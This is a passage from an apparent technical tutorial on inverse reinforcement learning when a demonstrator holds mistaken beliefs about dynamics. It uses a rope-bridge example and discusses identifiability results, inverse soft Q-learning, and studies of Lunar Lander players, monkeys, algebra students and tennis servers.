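In a task with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has three free probabilities in each state, or 30 in total. The reward has 40 entries, and the beliefs consist of 40 distributions over 10 next states, each with nine free probabilities, or 360 in total. The 30 choice probabilities cannot determine these 400 unknowns. Even if the learner knew the beliefs exactly, it would still have 40 unknown rewards and only 30 choice probabilities, and the ten remaining degrees of freedom are the ten values of $h$. Rawat and Rust also treat the discount factor as unknown.

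For the traveller at the gorge, let $p$ be her believed chance that the bridge holds and $x$ the worth of a fall. Her choices imply

$$10p + (1-p)\,x = 9, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad (1-p)(10-x) = 1.$$

The second form is the equation of a curve. The chance of a fall, multiplied by how much worse a fall is than a safe crossing, must equal 1. She may expect to fall on half of her crossings and consider a fall 2 worse, or expect to fall once in a thousand crossings and consider it 1,000 worse. Observing more trips lets the learner locate the curve more precisely, but not determine which point on it describes her. To find even the curve, the learner must already know that the rewards are 10 for a safe crossing and 8 for the road.

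### Why simplicity does not break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can fail badly by choosing the simplest of these explanations. They consider a demonstrator of unknown rationality and divide her behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. Mistaken beliefs are one of the flaws a planner can have.

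Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. One pair combines the negative of the true reward with a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before acting on it. This pair is almost as simple as the true one, because reversing the sign adds only a very short instruction. Another pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. A learner that accepted a wrong pair could choose actions that serve the demonstrator very poorly.

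Even without these planners, which may look contrived, mistaken beliefs can reverse the sign of every reward in the bridge example. Suppose the road is worth −8, a safe crossing −10 and a fall +10. A traveller with these rewards who believes the bridge holds 85 percent of the time values crossing at 0.85 × (−10) + 0.15 × 10 = −7. That is 1 more than the road, so she takes the bridge on 73 percent of trips, as our traveller does. She plans soft-optimally, and her belief is closer to the true 80 percent than our traveller's 95 percent. A learner that preferred the explanation with the most accurate beliefs would therefore wrongly infer that our traveller wants to fall.

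One reply is that nobody interprets behaviour with so few assumptions. We assume, for example, that people would rather cross a gorge than fall into it. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for this, concluding that the learner needs simple "normative" assumptions that it cannot deduce from observation alone.

Such assumptions can be quite weak and still be useful. Suppose staying at home is worth 0 to the traveller, and a fall is no better than staying at home. Then $10 - x$ is at least 10, so she must believe the bridge holds at least 90 percent of the time. The assumption is also enough to choose the road for her under the real odds, even though $x$ could be any value of 0 or less. Her choices can't test the assumption, however, because the record could look exactly the same if she enjoyed falling.

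Skalse and Abate point out that the impossibility results concern a learner that infers the reward and the model of behaviour together from a single stream of data. The results may not apply if the learner also has a second kind of data, or if there are restrictions on what the demonstrator might want or believe.

| Extra evidence | What it can identify | What the learner must assume |
|---|---|---|
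| Choices under a known reward, or a known change in reward | Beliefs about outcomes that differ in value | She wants nothing else, or the change has the stated worth to her |
| An action of known reward in each state | The reward, once the beliefs are known | The known rewards are correct |
| A restricted form for the reward or the beliefs | Sometimes both | The restriction is true |
| Stated beliefs | The beliefs she reports | She acts on what she reports |
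| Choices in several environments | The reward, up to a constant | Her tastes are the same in each, and the learner knows what she believes about each |
| Recorded outcomes | The real dynamics, $P$ | To use them as beliefs: $P_B = P$ |

### Choices under a known reward

Knowing one reward lets the learner infer a belief from a choice frequency. If the learner knows that a fall is worth −10 to the traveller, then $10 - x$ is 20 and her believed chance of a fall must be 1/20.

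In the task with 10 states and 4 actions, a learner that knows the whole reward must still infer 360 belief parameters from only 30 choice probabilities. If nothing restricts the beliefs, the learner needs at least 12 tasks with different known rewards, and the demonstrator must hold the same beliefs in all of them. Within each task, her choices depend only on the expected value of the next state, so they don't show how she divides probability between two outcomes she values equally.

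Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves. The researchers set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, used the score as the state and the direction of the serve as the action, and restricted the form of the beliefs. They could then infer from the serves how each player thinks direction affects the chance of winning. If a player also wanted to save energy for later games, they would mistake that preference for a false belief, whereas the usual error is to mistake a false belief for a preference. Reddy and colleagues also relied on known goals.

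A known change in the reward can be enough to separate beliefs from rewards, even when the reward itself is unknown. Suppose an insurer offers the traveller a payment worth 10 to her whenever she falls. This raises the value of the bridge by $10(1-p)$. If she now takes the bridge on 82 percent of trips, its value has risen from 9 to 9.5, so she puts the chance of a fall at 5 percent. The curve then gives $x = -10$. A gambler's response to changing odds reveals her probabilities in the same way. The method fails if the learner uses the wrong value for the payment, for example because money is less useful to the traveller after a fall.

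### An action whose reward is already known

Anchors, which GLADIUS uses to fix the level of the values, are also the economists' standard way to fix the potential $h$. Kang gives a short proof that they work, which follows a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar. If $a_s$ is the anchor action in state $s$, the soft-optimal policy satisfies $\log\pi(a_s|s) = Q(s,a_s) - V(s)$, so

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \log \pi(a_s|s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_B(s'|s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

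If the learner knows the beliefs, $V$ is the only unknown, and there is one linear equation for each state. The discount factor guarantees exactly one solution. The learner can then use $V$ to calculate all the other rewards. In the count above, ten anchors reduce the number of unknown rewards from 40 to 30, which equals the number of choice probabilities.

However, the same calculation works for any beliefs the learner assumes, so an anchor selects one reward for each candidate set of beliefs but rules out no candidate. In the commute, suppose the learner knows that the ring road is worth −2 and sitting in a jam −4, and wants the reward for setting out over the bridge. If $q$ is the commuter's believed chance of a jam, her choices imply a reward of $-1.36 + 3.6q$. This is −1 if she expects a jam on one morning in ten and +0.44 if she expects one on half of mornings.

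Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang's description is fair for reproducing behaviour under the same dynamics, because a wrong anchor fits the choices as well as the right one. But the anchor matters a great deal once someone uses the reward for anything else. If the road were worth 7 to the traveller instead of 8, the bridge would be worth 8 and a fall −30, not −10.

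An option to leave for good is a convenient reference point for measuring rewards, because the demonstrator has little to form beliefs about after leaving. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serialised fiction, who can stop at any episode. The model sets the reward for stopping, and for everything after it, to zero. This identifies the reward for reading on, given what readers expect from the next episode. But the method infers those expectations from the episodes that actually followed. If a reader continues because she expects the story to improve more than it does, the method will overestimate how much she enjoys the current episode.

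### Restricting what she might want or believe

If the learner assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the demonstrator can be wrong about only one number, such as how often a move slips, the 400 unknowns in the example fall to 11, fewer than the 30 choice probabilities.

A favourable count is necessary but not sufficient. Even with known dynamics, choices identify a reward for states only if every non-constant potential has a shaping term that varies with the action. If all actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, no shaping term varies with the action, and we cannot infer from the choices which states the demonstrator likes.

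Adversarial IRL (2018) relies on a restriction of this kind. It fits the sum of a reward and a shaping term, in the hope that the reward will stay valid under new dynamics. According to Kang, its guarantee holds only if the reward depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and training reaches an exact optimum. When the method works, the benefit can be large. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. With the reward from adversarial IRL, the robot learned a new crawling gait, while a policy trained by an imitation method failed completely. But the test did not involve a demonstrator with mistaken beliefs.

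A deadline can separate immediate rewards from expectations. Cao and colleagues study a reward that stays the same until a known end date, after which the remaining value is also known. If nothing after the deadline matters, the last choice satisfies

$$\log \pi_{\text{last}}(a|s) = r(s,a) - V_{\text{last}}(s),$$

which contains no transition probabilities. Imagine an employee who can spend each day training or doing routine work. On the last day of her contract, training no longer leads anywhere, so her choice shows how much she enjoys it. If she trained far more often in earlier weeks, the difference reflects what she expected the training to bring. Cao and colleagues prove that choices up to the deadline identify the reward up to a constant if the learner knows the dynamics and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

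The last choice is independent of beliefs only if the reward depends on the action itself rather than on its uncertain outcome. Observing that choice wouldn't help with the traveller, because her beliefs about falling affect the immediate reward she expects from the bridge.

A Bayesian learner can replace a restriction with a prior that makes certain beliefs or rewards unlikely without ruling them out. If two explanations fit the choices equally well, their relative probability depends only on the prior.

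### Asking for her beliefs

The learner can also ask the demonstrator what she expects. The economist Charles Manski argued for this in 2004. Observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so he proposed using surveys to measure expectations as probabilities instead of assuming them.

If the traveller says the bridge holds 95 percent of the time, the curve gives −10 for a fall. But her answer has to be precise when the outcome is rare. If she rounds to the nearest 5 percent, "95" could mean anything from 92.5 to 97.5, and the inferred value of a fall could be anywhere from about −3 to −30. The advantage of an insurance offer over a survey is that she answers it with her choices.

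The learner must also assume that she acts on the belief she states. She might repeat the figure on a sign by the bridge and still cross as though the bridge were safer than that. Nobody can answer 360 questions about transition probabilities, so the learner has to choose a few. The most useful ones concern outcomes that differ greatly in value, because mistakes about their probabilities have the largest effect on the inferred reward.

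### The same tastes in two environments

Another approach is to watch people with the same reward in two environments. Suppose that their policies are $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, their transition models $P_1$ and $P_2$, and their value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$. The formula for the reward must give the same answer in both, so for every state and action

$$\log \pi_1(a|s) + v_1(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_1(s'|s,a)\,v_1(s') = \log \pi_2(a|s) + v_2(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_2(s'|s,a)\,v_2(s').$$

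In the task with 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 linear equations for 20 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, the equations either have no solution or identify the reward up to a constant. The environments differ enough when no shaping term under $P_1$ matches one under $P_2$, except when at least one of the two potentials is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a matching pair would change the reward identically in both environments without affecting either policy.

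Two people who live in the same environment but discount the future differently can also provide the evidence, if the learner knows both discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies this case and the case of three environments. For a learner that can choose its environments freely, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm that approximates a reward on $d$ states to within $\epsilon$, using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of $d/\epsilon$.

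The bridge shows how the method works. Suppose the learner knows neither the worth of a fall, $x$, nor whether the traveller gets a bonus $b$ from using the bridge. At first the bridge holds 95 percent of the time, she knows this, and she takes it on 73 percent of trips. Then engineers repair it, she learns that it now holds 99 percent of the time, and she takes it on 86 percent of trips, which implies a value of 9.8. So

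$$9.5 + 0.05x + b = 9, \qquad 9.9 + 0.01x + b = 9.8.$$

The only solution is $x = -10$ and $b = 0$, her true reward. The repair changed the chance of a fall by only 0.04, so an error of 0.1 in the difference between the two inferred values would move $x$ by 2.5. More generally, Cao and colleagues point out that two environments that barely differ may identify the reward in theory, but small errors in the estimated policies will then produce large errors in the reward.

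### When she doesn't notice the change

The two-environment theorem assumes that each person plans with the transition model that the learner attributes to her. Suppose the traveller never hears about the repair. She still believes that the bridge holds 95 percent of the time, so she still takes it on 73 percent of trips. The learner, which assumes that she knows about the repair, now has

$$9.5 + 0.05x + b = 9, \qquad 9.9 + 0.01x + b = 9.$$

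The solution is $x = +10$ and $b = -1$. Because she didn't respond to the improved safety, the learner infers that she is indifferent between falling and crossing safely, and that she mildly dislikes the bridge.

Something similar happens in any task. If the demonstrator ignores the change completely, then $\pi_1 = \pi_2$ and the equations hold when $v_1$ and $v_2$ are constant. If the environments also meet the condition of Cao and colleagues, every solution gives the reward $\log \pi(a|s)$ plus a constant. The learner therefore infers that she doesn't care where her actions lead. Having 40 equations for 20 unknowns doesn't expose the mistake, because the solution fits all of them exactly. If she notices only part of the change, the equations may contradict each other, but the contradiction wouldn't show whether her beliefs or her tastes caused it.

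Adding environments doesn't help a learner that has no information about the demonstrator's beliefs. Each one adds 30 choice probabilities but up to 360 unknown beliefs. For the wider problem of unknown planning flaws, Armstrong and Mindermann likewise conclude that observing the policy in any number of environments cannot resolve the ambiguity.

Recorded crossings of the repaired bridge wouldn't help either, since they don't show whether the traveller knows about the repair. She might eventually work it out for herself, but if she judged only by her own crossings, she would need about 59 in a row without a fall to reject the old figure at the usual 5 percent significance level.

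## Learning a demonstrator's mistaken dynamics from tasks with known goals

Suppose that someone hangs a safety net under the rope bridge. A fall now does the traveller no harm, and the learner knows that it is worth 0 to her, while the road is still worth 8 and a safe crossing 10. She takes the bridge on 82 percent of trips, so it must be worth about 9.5 to her. If $p$ is her believed chance that the bridge holds, then

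$$10p + 0\,(1-p) = 9.5, \qquad p = 0.95.$$

The learner then goes back to the trips she made without the net, when she took the bridge 73 percent of the time and its value to her was 9. It holds her belief at 0.95 and solves

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05\,x = 9, \qquad x = -10,$$

which is the true worth of a fall to her. With this reward and the real odds, a learner choosing for her would take the road.

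Reddy and colleagues used a two-step procedure in 2018. The learner first watches the demonstrator in training tasks whose rewards it knows, and looks for the beliefs $P_B$ that best explain her choices. It then uses those beliefs as $P_L$ in an ordinary IRL algorithm to infer the unknown reward of another task. The impossibility results don't rule this out, because the learner also has evidence from tasks with known rewards.

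The first step does not use what happened after each choice, so the learner would get 0.95 from the net even if it never saw whether she reached the far side.

The second step still has the usual ambiguity about shaping, so the learner needs an anchor or a restriction on the reward. In the example, it already knew the values of the road and of a safe crossing. The learner can also infer the demonstrator's beliefs only about actions that the training tasks involve. The net lets it infer her beliefs about the bridge but not about the old ladder.

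### Choosing a training task

A small error in the estimate of her belief produces a large error in the inferred value of a fall. After 100 trips with the net, the 95 percent confidence interval for her belief runs from about 0.90 to 1, so the value of a fall could be anything from 0 down. Estimating her belief to within 0.01 would take about 2,600 trips, and even then the inferred value could be anywhere from about −7 to −15.

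A training task with higher stakes makes it possible to estimate her belief from far fewer trips. Suppose a fall is worth a known −30 instead of 0, perhaps as a penalty in a game. If she believes she has a 0.95 chance of crossing safely, the bridge is worth 8 to her, the same as the road, and she takes each half the time. A hundred trips are now enough to find her belief to within 0.01, because a change of 0.01 in her belief changes the value of the bridge by 0.4 rather than 0.1.

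The learner must also know the demonstrator's true rewards in the training task. If she doubts the net and values a fall into it at −2, she takes the bridge on 80 percent of trips. A learner that assumes she values that fall at 0 infers a belief of 0.94 and estimates the value of a fall without the net at about −7.

How consistently she chooses matters too. The soft-optimal policy assumes that a difference of 1 in value shifts the log-odds of her choices by 1. If her choices are really twice as sensitive to value, the 82 percent implies a belief of 0.875, and a fall without the net is worth only −2. The net alone can't distinguish these two possibilities, but the game with the penalty can. In that game, she takes the bridge on half of trips if the policy's assumption is right, and on about one trip in 400 if she is twice as sensitive.

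In the published reviews of Reddy and colleagues' paper, one referee asked how anyone would get a person to optimise a prescribed reward outside a video game. The method suits games, sport, school exercises and remote control of a robot, where the person usually accepts the stated goal. It suits the traveller less well, because few people would set up a net to find out what she believes.

### Inverse soft Q-learning

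With one action and one unknown probability, the belief can be calculated by hand. In a longer task, each candidate set of beliefs implies a different planning problem, and solving these problems one by one is slow. Reddy and colleagues' 2018 algorithm, *inverse soft Q-learning*, instead searches for the beliefs and the long-run values together.

Let there be $n$ training tasks with known rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$. Each task has its own values $Q_i$ and $V_i$, because the goals differ, but all tasks share the same beliefs $P_B$. For each task, state and action, define the *soft Bellman error*

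$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} P_B(s'|s,a)\,\big(R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big).$$

The term $\delta_i(s,a)$ is the gap between the value the learner assigns to an action and the value implied by the known reward and the candidate beliefs. The learner looks for the $Q_i$ and $P_B$ that make the recorded choices most likely while keeping every $\delta_i(s,a)$ at zero. Without that constraint, it could choose values that reproduce any behaviour, whatever the beliefs were. Because the rewards are fixed, the constraint means that the learner can explain the choices only by changing the beliefs.

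Enforcing the constraint exactly is hard, so Reddy and colleagues put it into the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(a|s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{s,a} \delta_i(s,a)^2.$$

$D_i$ contains the demonstrations for task $i$, $\pi_i$ is the soft-optimal policy that follows from $Q_i$, and $\rho$ is a constant. The first term rewards a good fit to the choices, and the second penalises values that don't follow from the beliefs. If $\rho$ is too small, the algorithm can fit the choices with values that don't follow from any beliefs. One referee called the penalty approach simple but inefficient and unstable. Another preferred to describe the formula as two competing objectives, since the errors aren't guaranteed to reach zero.

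When states are continuous, the algorithm can't add up the penalty over all of them, so it uses a sample collected by following a random policy in the real environment. It also can't easily average over all possible next states, so it assumes that the demonstrator expects each action to have one certain outcome. This version could not represent the traveller, who thinks the bridge will probably hold but might not.

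### Why one training task is not enough

When a demonstrator pursues only one known goal, many beliefs about the dynamics can explain her actions, including strange ones. A player who is trying to reach the top right corner of a grid and keeps pressing "left" may have the buttons mixed up, or she may equally well believe that "left" will carry her straight to the corner from wherever she is. Reddy and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the fitted model predicts the best possible next state whatever the player does.

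Such explanations become less plausible as she is observed pursuing more goals. If the target moves to the bottom left and she now presses "right", a belief that "left" leads to the top right corner does little to explain her behavior, while a belief that the two buttons are swapped explains both presses.

The learner needs more tasks when the demonstrator's beliefs can vary more freely. Reddy and colleagues tested the algorithm on a seven-by-seven grid with four moves. A full table of beliefs for this grid has about 9,400 free probabilities, and each training task supplies 147 choice probabilities. By the count in the previous section, even 49 tasks, one for each possible target cell, would not be enough to determine every entry.

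They therefore also tried a restriction that they call the *action intent prior*. It assumes that the demonstrator expects each action to do what some real action does:

$$P_B(s'|s,a) = \sum_{a'} P(s'|s,a')\, f(a'|s,a).$$

Here $f(a'|s,a)$ is the probability that she intends the effect of $a'$ when she takes action $a$ in state $s$. For each $s$ and $a$, these probabilities sum to 1 over $a'$. The learner estimates $f$ instead of the full table, which reduces the unknowns on the grid to about 590. By the same count, four tasks could supply that many choice probabilities.

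The restriction requires the learner to know the real dynamics, and it excludes some ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model of the gorge records only whether the traveller gets across. The road always gets her across and the bridge works 80 percent of the time, so a mixture of the two can represent any believed chance between 80 and 100 percent, including hers. No mixture can represent the belief that the bridge holds only half the time, because no real action is that dangerous.

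### Tests with simulated demonstrators

The simulated players in the grid experiments were wrong about what the buttons did. For one player, Reddy and colleagues scrambled the buttons the same way everywhere. For another, the scrambling varied by location, so "left" might move the player down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. The algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations for each training task.

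The estimates of the players' beliefs improved with more training tasks. The first player's beliefs were much easier to learn than the second's. The action intent prior sometimes helped when the scrambling was uniform, and had mixed effects when the scrambling varied.

The test of reward inference used only the uniformly scrambled buttons. It compared three ways of inferring a reward from the player's misguided moves, with a random policy as a baseline. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed when it assumed that she knew what the buttons really did and succeeded when it used the beliefs inferred in the first step. The third method, a variant of Herman and colleagues' approach, estimated her reward and beliefs at the same time. It did better than the random policy but much worse than the two-step procedure.

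Reddy and colleagues connect this result with the theoretical difficulty of inferring someone's goals and flaws together. The connection seems right, but the comparison is uneven because the two-step learner was given tasks with known rewards. A referee similarly complained that the methods rest on quite different assumptions. Reddy and colleagues say their algorithm can in principle run with unknown rewards, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

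In another simulation, with continuous states, a player uses four arrow keys to steer a point towards a target in a square. The keys change the point's velocity, so it keeps drifting after she lets go, but she believes that they set its velocity and that it will stop at once. This mistake was modelled on research from 1981 showing that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. It makes her swing the point back and forth around the target or steer it out of the square. From her failures on 49 targets, the algorithm correctly inferred that she expected no inertia and thought she was controlling velocity rather than acceleration.

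These simulations check that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. The players had fixed beliefs and planned well using them, and the experimenters knew the players' goals exactly.

### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Real people may not satisfy any of these assumptions, so Reddy and colleagues also studied the 12 Lunar Lander players mentioned earlier. The players had to land between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine training tasks. The algorithm searched over seven physics settings, including engine power and game speed, for the values that would make the participants' play closest to optimal. It found the slower game speed reported earlier.

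They then used the recovered beliefs to help the participants. When a participant pressed a key, an assistance program worked out where she expected the craft to go next. It then carried out the real action most likely to take it there. In symbols, if she chose action $a^h$ in state $s$, the program executed

$$\arg\min_a \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_B(\cdot|s,a^h)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot|s,a)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two predictions of the next state.

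With assistance, participants landed successfully more often ($F(1,11) = 109.58$) and crashed less often ($F(1,11) = 126.33$), and both changes were significant ($p < 0.0001$). With two conditions, $F$ is the square of the ratio of the average change to its standard error, so these changes were about 10 and 11 standard errors from zero. The craft's average speed fell by 30 percent, and participants went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which helped them to steady it.

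They also rated several statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |
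| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The high score in the first row supports the assumption that participants knew the goal, and the lower score in the second suggests that the physics was the harder part. The two rows about actions show that participants felt the game carried out their intentions much better when a program was replacing their key presses, while their sense that it carried out the presses themselves hardly changed.

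The study tested whether the program could assist a player, not whether it could recover her reward. To assist her, the program only has to estimate where she is trying to go next. One referee suggested adding a second objective, such as hovering, which would have been a step towards testing whether the program could infer intent on an unfamiliar task. The only evidence that the full two-step procedure recovers rewards therefore comes from the simulated grid.

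Reddy and colleagues couldn't check the recovered beliefs directly, but they argue that successful assistance gives them confidence in those beliefs. This success is some evidence, though a program that slows the craft down might help almost all beginners, regardless of their beliefs about gravity.

The recovered beliefs were also very simple. Reddy and colleagues count at most seven parameters in the models of belief for the continuous tasks, although they list eight free entries for the moving point. They write that larger models would need better ways of ruling out implausible beliefs. Describing someone's beliefs about a city's traffic or how a disease responds to treatment would take far more than eight parameters.

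### What monkeys expect a cursor to do

Neuroscientists have inferred mistaken dynamics in more tightly controlled experiments. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) had two rhesus monkeys move a cursor to targets on a screen with their brain activity. They recorded tens of neurons in each monkey's motor cortex and wrote the linear rule that turned this activity into cursor movement, so they knew the real dynamics exactly. They also knew the goal of each movement, which was to reach the target.

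The two monkeys saw the effects of their commands 100 and 133 milliseconds late. But their commands pointed closest to the target when Golub and colleagues drew them starting at the cursor's current position, which the monkeys could not yet see. This suggests that the monkeys were predicting where the cursor was.

Golub and colleagues estimated the rule behind those predictions by assuming that a monkey always aims straight at the target from where it thinks the cursor is. They fitted a second linear rule to make the recorded commands aim as close to the target as possible. On held-out trials, the commands missed the target by much less under this rule than under the real one. The mismatch between the two rules explained roughly 65 percent of the movement errors.

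The monkeys were practised and hit nearly every target, on average in less than a second, yet they seem to have had the dynamics partly wrong. This weakens the argument that experience makes beliefs accurate. The estimate depends on the assumption about aiming, because a monkey that deliberately took a curved path would appear to misunderstand how the cursor moves.

### What students think the rules are

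A good teacher can often work out what a student has misunderstood by watching her tackle a problem. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, aimed to automate this. The goal is known from the exercise, so the program searches for beliefs that would make the student's actions sensible. A later paper, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), describes two laboratory experiments in which the model recovered people's beliefs in a simple environment about as accurately as human observers did.

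According to Reddy and colleagues, this line of work chooses from a fixed list of candidate beliefs rather than estimating continuous quantities. Choosing from a short list takes much less data. Suppose the learner knows that the traveller believes either 95 percent or the correct 80 percent. With the net in place, she would take the bridge on 82 percent of trips under the first belief and on half of them under the second. If she takes it on 8 trips out of 10, the first belief is about seven times better supported than the second. The risk is that her real belief isn't on the list.

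Rafferty and Griffiths (2014), in *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, applied the method to students' written solutions of equations, without restricting which steps the students could take. Algebra has an advantage over the gorge example because a student writes down the result she expects from each operation, while the traveller's record shows only where the traveller actually ended up. For example, a student who turns 3(2 + 5x) into 6 + 5x shows how she believes brackets expand.

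A wrong step in a student's algebra can have more than one explanation. Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, distinguish false rules, such as adding 1 and 3x to get 4x, from arithmetic errors, such as adding −3 and 5 to get −2. A single wrong line could be a slip, but a student who makes the same mistake throughout a worksheet probably believes a false rule. The distinction matters to a tutor, who would explain the correct rule to that student but suggest that a student who slipped check the arithmetic.

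### What tennis players believe about their serves

Professional athletes have a strong incentive to form accurate beliefs about their sport. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), introduced in the previous section, takes winning the service game as the server's known goal. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. For each direction, the server has beliefs about the chance that the serve goes in and the chance of winning the rally if it does. Both chances may depend on the score and on the directions of the two previous first serves.

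There are 324 combinations of score and recent serves, so an unrestricted model would need 4,536 parameters for each pair of players. Anderson and colleagues restricted the beliefs to 32 parameters and added one for the randomness of the server's choices. They fitted three kinds of planner to the same data. The first plans only for the current serve, the second for the current point (including a possible second serve), and the third for the whole game.

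They conclude that the servers' losses come mainly from wrong beliefs about their own and the receiver's strengths, rather than from an inability to optimise. They estimate that the best response to the real probabilities would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 percent to 91.5 percent, assuming that Djokovic doesn't adapt, which he eventually would. Tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. In their example, a server who wins 55 percent of points instead of 50 wins about 62 percent of games.

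The fitted randomness was close to zero, so in the model each server almost always picks the direction he thinks is best. A server who uses all three directions must then consider them equally good. Anderson and colleagues observe that the estimated beliefs shift to make this true, since that lets the model match the observed serves. A server who varies his serves for some other reason would appear to have the same false belief.

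The model also uses one set of probabilities for both the server's beliefs and the results of his serves. Its estimates are therefore a compromise between what he seems to expect and what actually happens, whereas Reddy and colleagues' estimates depend on choices alone. Anderson and colleagues nearly always reject the planner who thinks about the whole game, because it implies beliefs that are too pessimistic. They would have less reason to reject it if their model let beliefs differ freely from results.

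It is also unclear which short-sighted planner to prefer. Anderson and colleagues report that the one that plans for the current point usually fits best. But across their ten pairings of elite players, it scores best of the three planners in five, the one that plans only for the current serve scores best in four, and the differences are often small. Each planner produces its own estimate of the server's beliefs.

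Researchers also disagree about whether these players are mistaken at all. Anderson and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 500,000 serves that supports the earlier finding that servers win equally often in each direction, as they should in equilibrium. They attribute the disagreement with their own results largely to their allowance for recent serves. Without it, they reject equal chances of winning the point for only two of the ten pairings.

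### Beliefs that change during training

The two-step procedure assumes that the demonstrator has the same beliefs about the dynamics in the training tasks as in the task of interest. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive. It is less reasonable for a beginner, and doing the training tasks can itself change the demonstrator's beliefs.

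In 100 trips with the net, the traveller takes the bridge 82 times and falls about 16 times, instead of the 4 she expected. She would presumably notice. Suppose she lowers her estimate to 90 percent, and the learner relies on the trips after that. She now takes the bridge on 73 percent of trips with the net, so the learner correctly infers her new estimate. But it applies this estimate to her earlier trips, which she made when her estimate was 95 percent, and concludes that a fall is worth 0 to her.

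One remedy is to record the demonstrator's choices without letting her see the results. The learner could ask which way she would go and end the session there. A referee raised the same point about the grid experiments, asking whether anyone could keep a false belief about the buttons while watching the buttons' effects. The simulated players could, because they could not learn, but a person might need only a few presses to correct the belief.

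If the demonstrator has to see the outcomes, the learner can place the training tasks as close as possible in time to the task of interest, ideally both before and after it. A difference between the estimates from before and after would show that her beliefs had changed. The learner could instead model how she learns, but this requires further assumptions about her. Golub and colleagues studied change more directly by altering the rule that moved the cursor to see whether the monkeys' internal models adapted.

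### Planning errors that look like false beliefs

People also make mistakes when they know the dynamics. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021) describes an agent in a maze that wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, where each key works only once. The agent plans with a rule of thumb that measures distances as if the doors weren't there. Sometimes it uses up all the keys it can reach and can no longer get the gem it wanted.

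Inverse soft Q-learning assumes nearly optimal planning, so it can't model an agent that follows a rule of thumb. It would have to attribute the wasted key to a false belief, for instance that keys are reusable. Knowing the agent's goal doesn't prevent this mistake, which comes from a wrong assumption about how the agent plans.

For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full one takes too much effort. The simplified version is then the correct $P_B$ for inferring a reward, because the choices depend on it. A survey would miss it, because the person would describe the real dynamics accurately.

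But a rule of thumb may apply only when a plan is long. Suppose two keys lie next to two doors, with the gem just beyond. Someone who believes that keys are reusable takes one key and gets stuck at the second door, whereas someone who merely plans carelessly can probably see far enough ahead to take both. A learner that had attributed the careless planner's earlier failure to a false belief would wrongly predict that she would take only one key in this shorter maze and, if it didn't know the gem's value, might conclude that she didn't want the gem.

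The slower game speed in the Lunar Lander study is open to a similar doubt. Participants may have expected the craft to move more slowly than it did, or they may have understood the physics but been unable to react in time. Slowing the game down could help distinguish these explanations, because it should remove most mistakes caused by slow reactions but not those caused by underestimating gravity.

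## Estimating a demonstrator's beliefs and rewards at the same time

Reddy and colleagues could estimate beliefs first because they knew the goals of some tasks, but often no task has a known goal. If the bridge has no net under it, the learner has only the traveller's ordinary trips from which to estimate both $p$, her believed chance that the bridge holds, and $x$, the worth of a fall. Her choices narrow the possibilities to the curve $(1-p)(10-x)=1$, so the learner needs something besides her choices to pick a point on it.

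### A neutral prior still picks an answer

A Bayesian learner gives every pair of belief and reward a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded choices under that pair. The rescaled products are the *posterior* probabilities. All pairs on the curve predict the same choices, so data from more trips never change their relative probabilities.

Suppose the learner tries to be neutral by treating all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and likewise all values of $x$, the worth of a fall, from −90 to 10. After a very large number of trips, the median estimates are $p = 0.90$ and $x = 0$. If the learner allows $x$ to be as low as −990, the medians move to about 0.97 and −22, although nothing about the traveller has changed.

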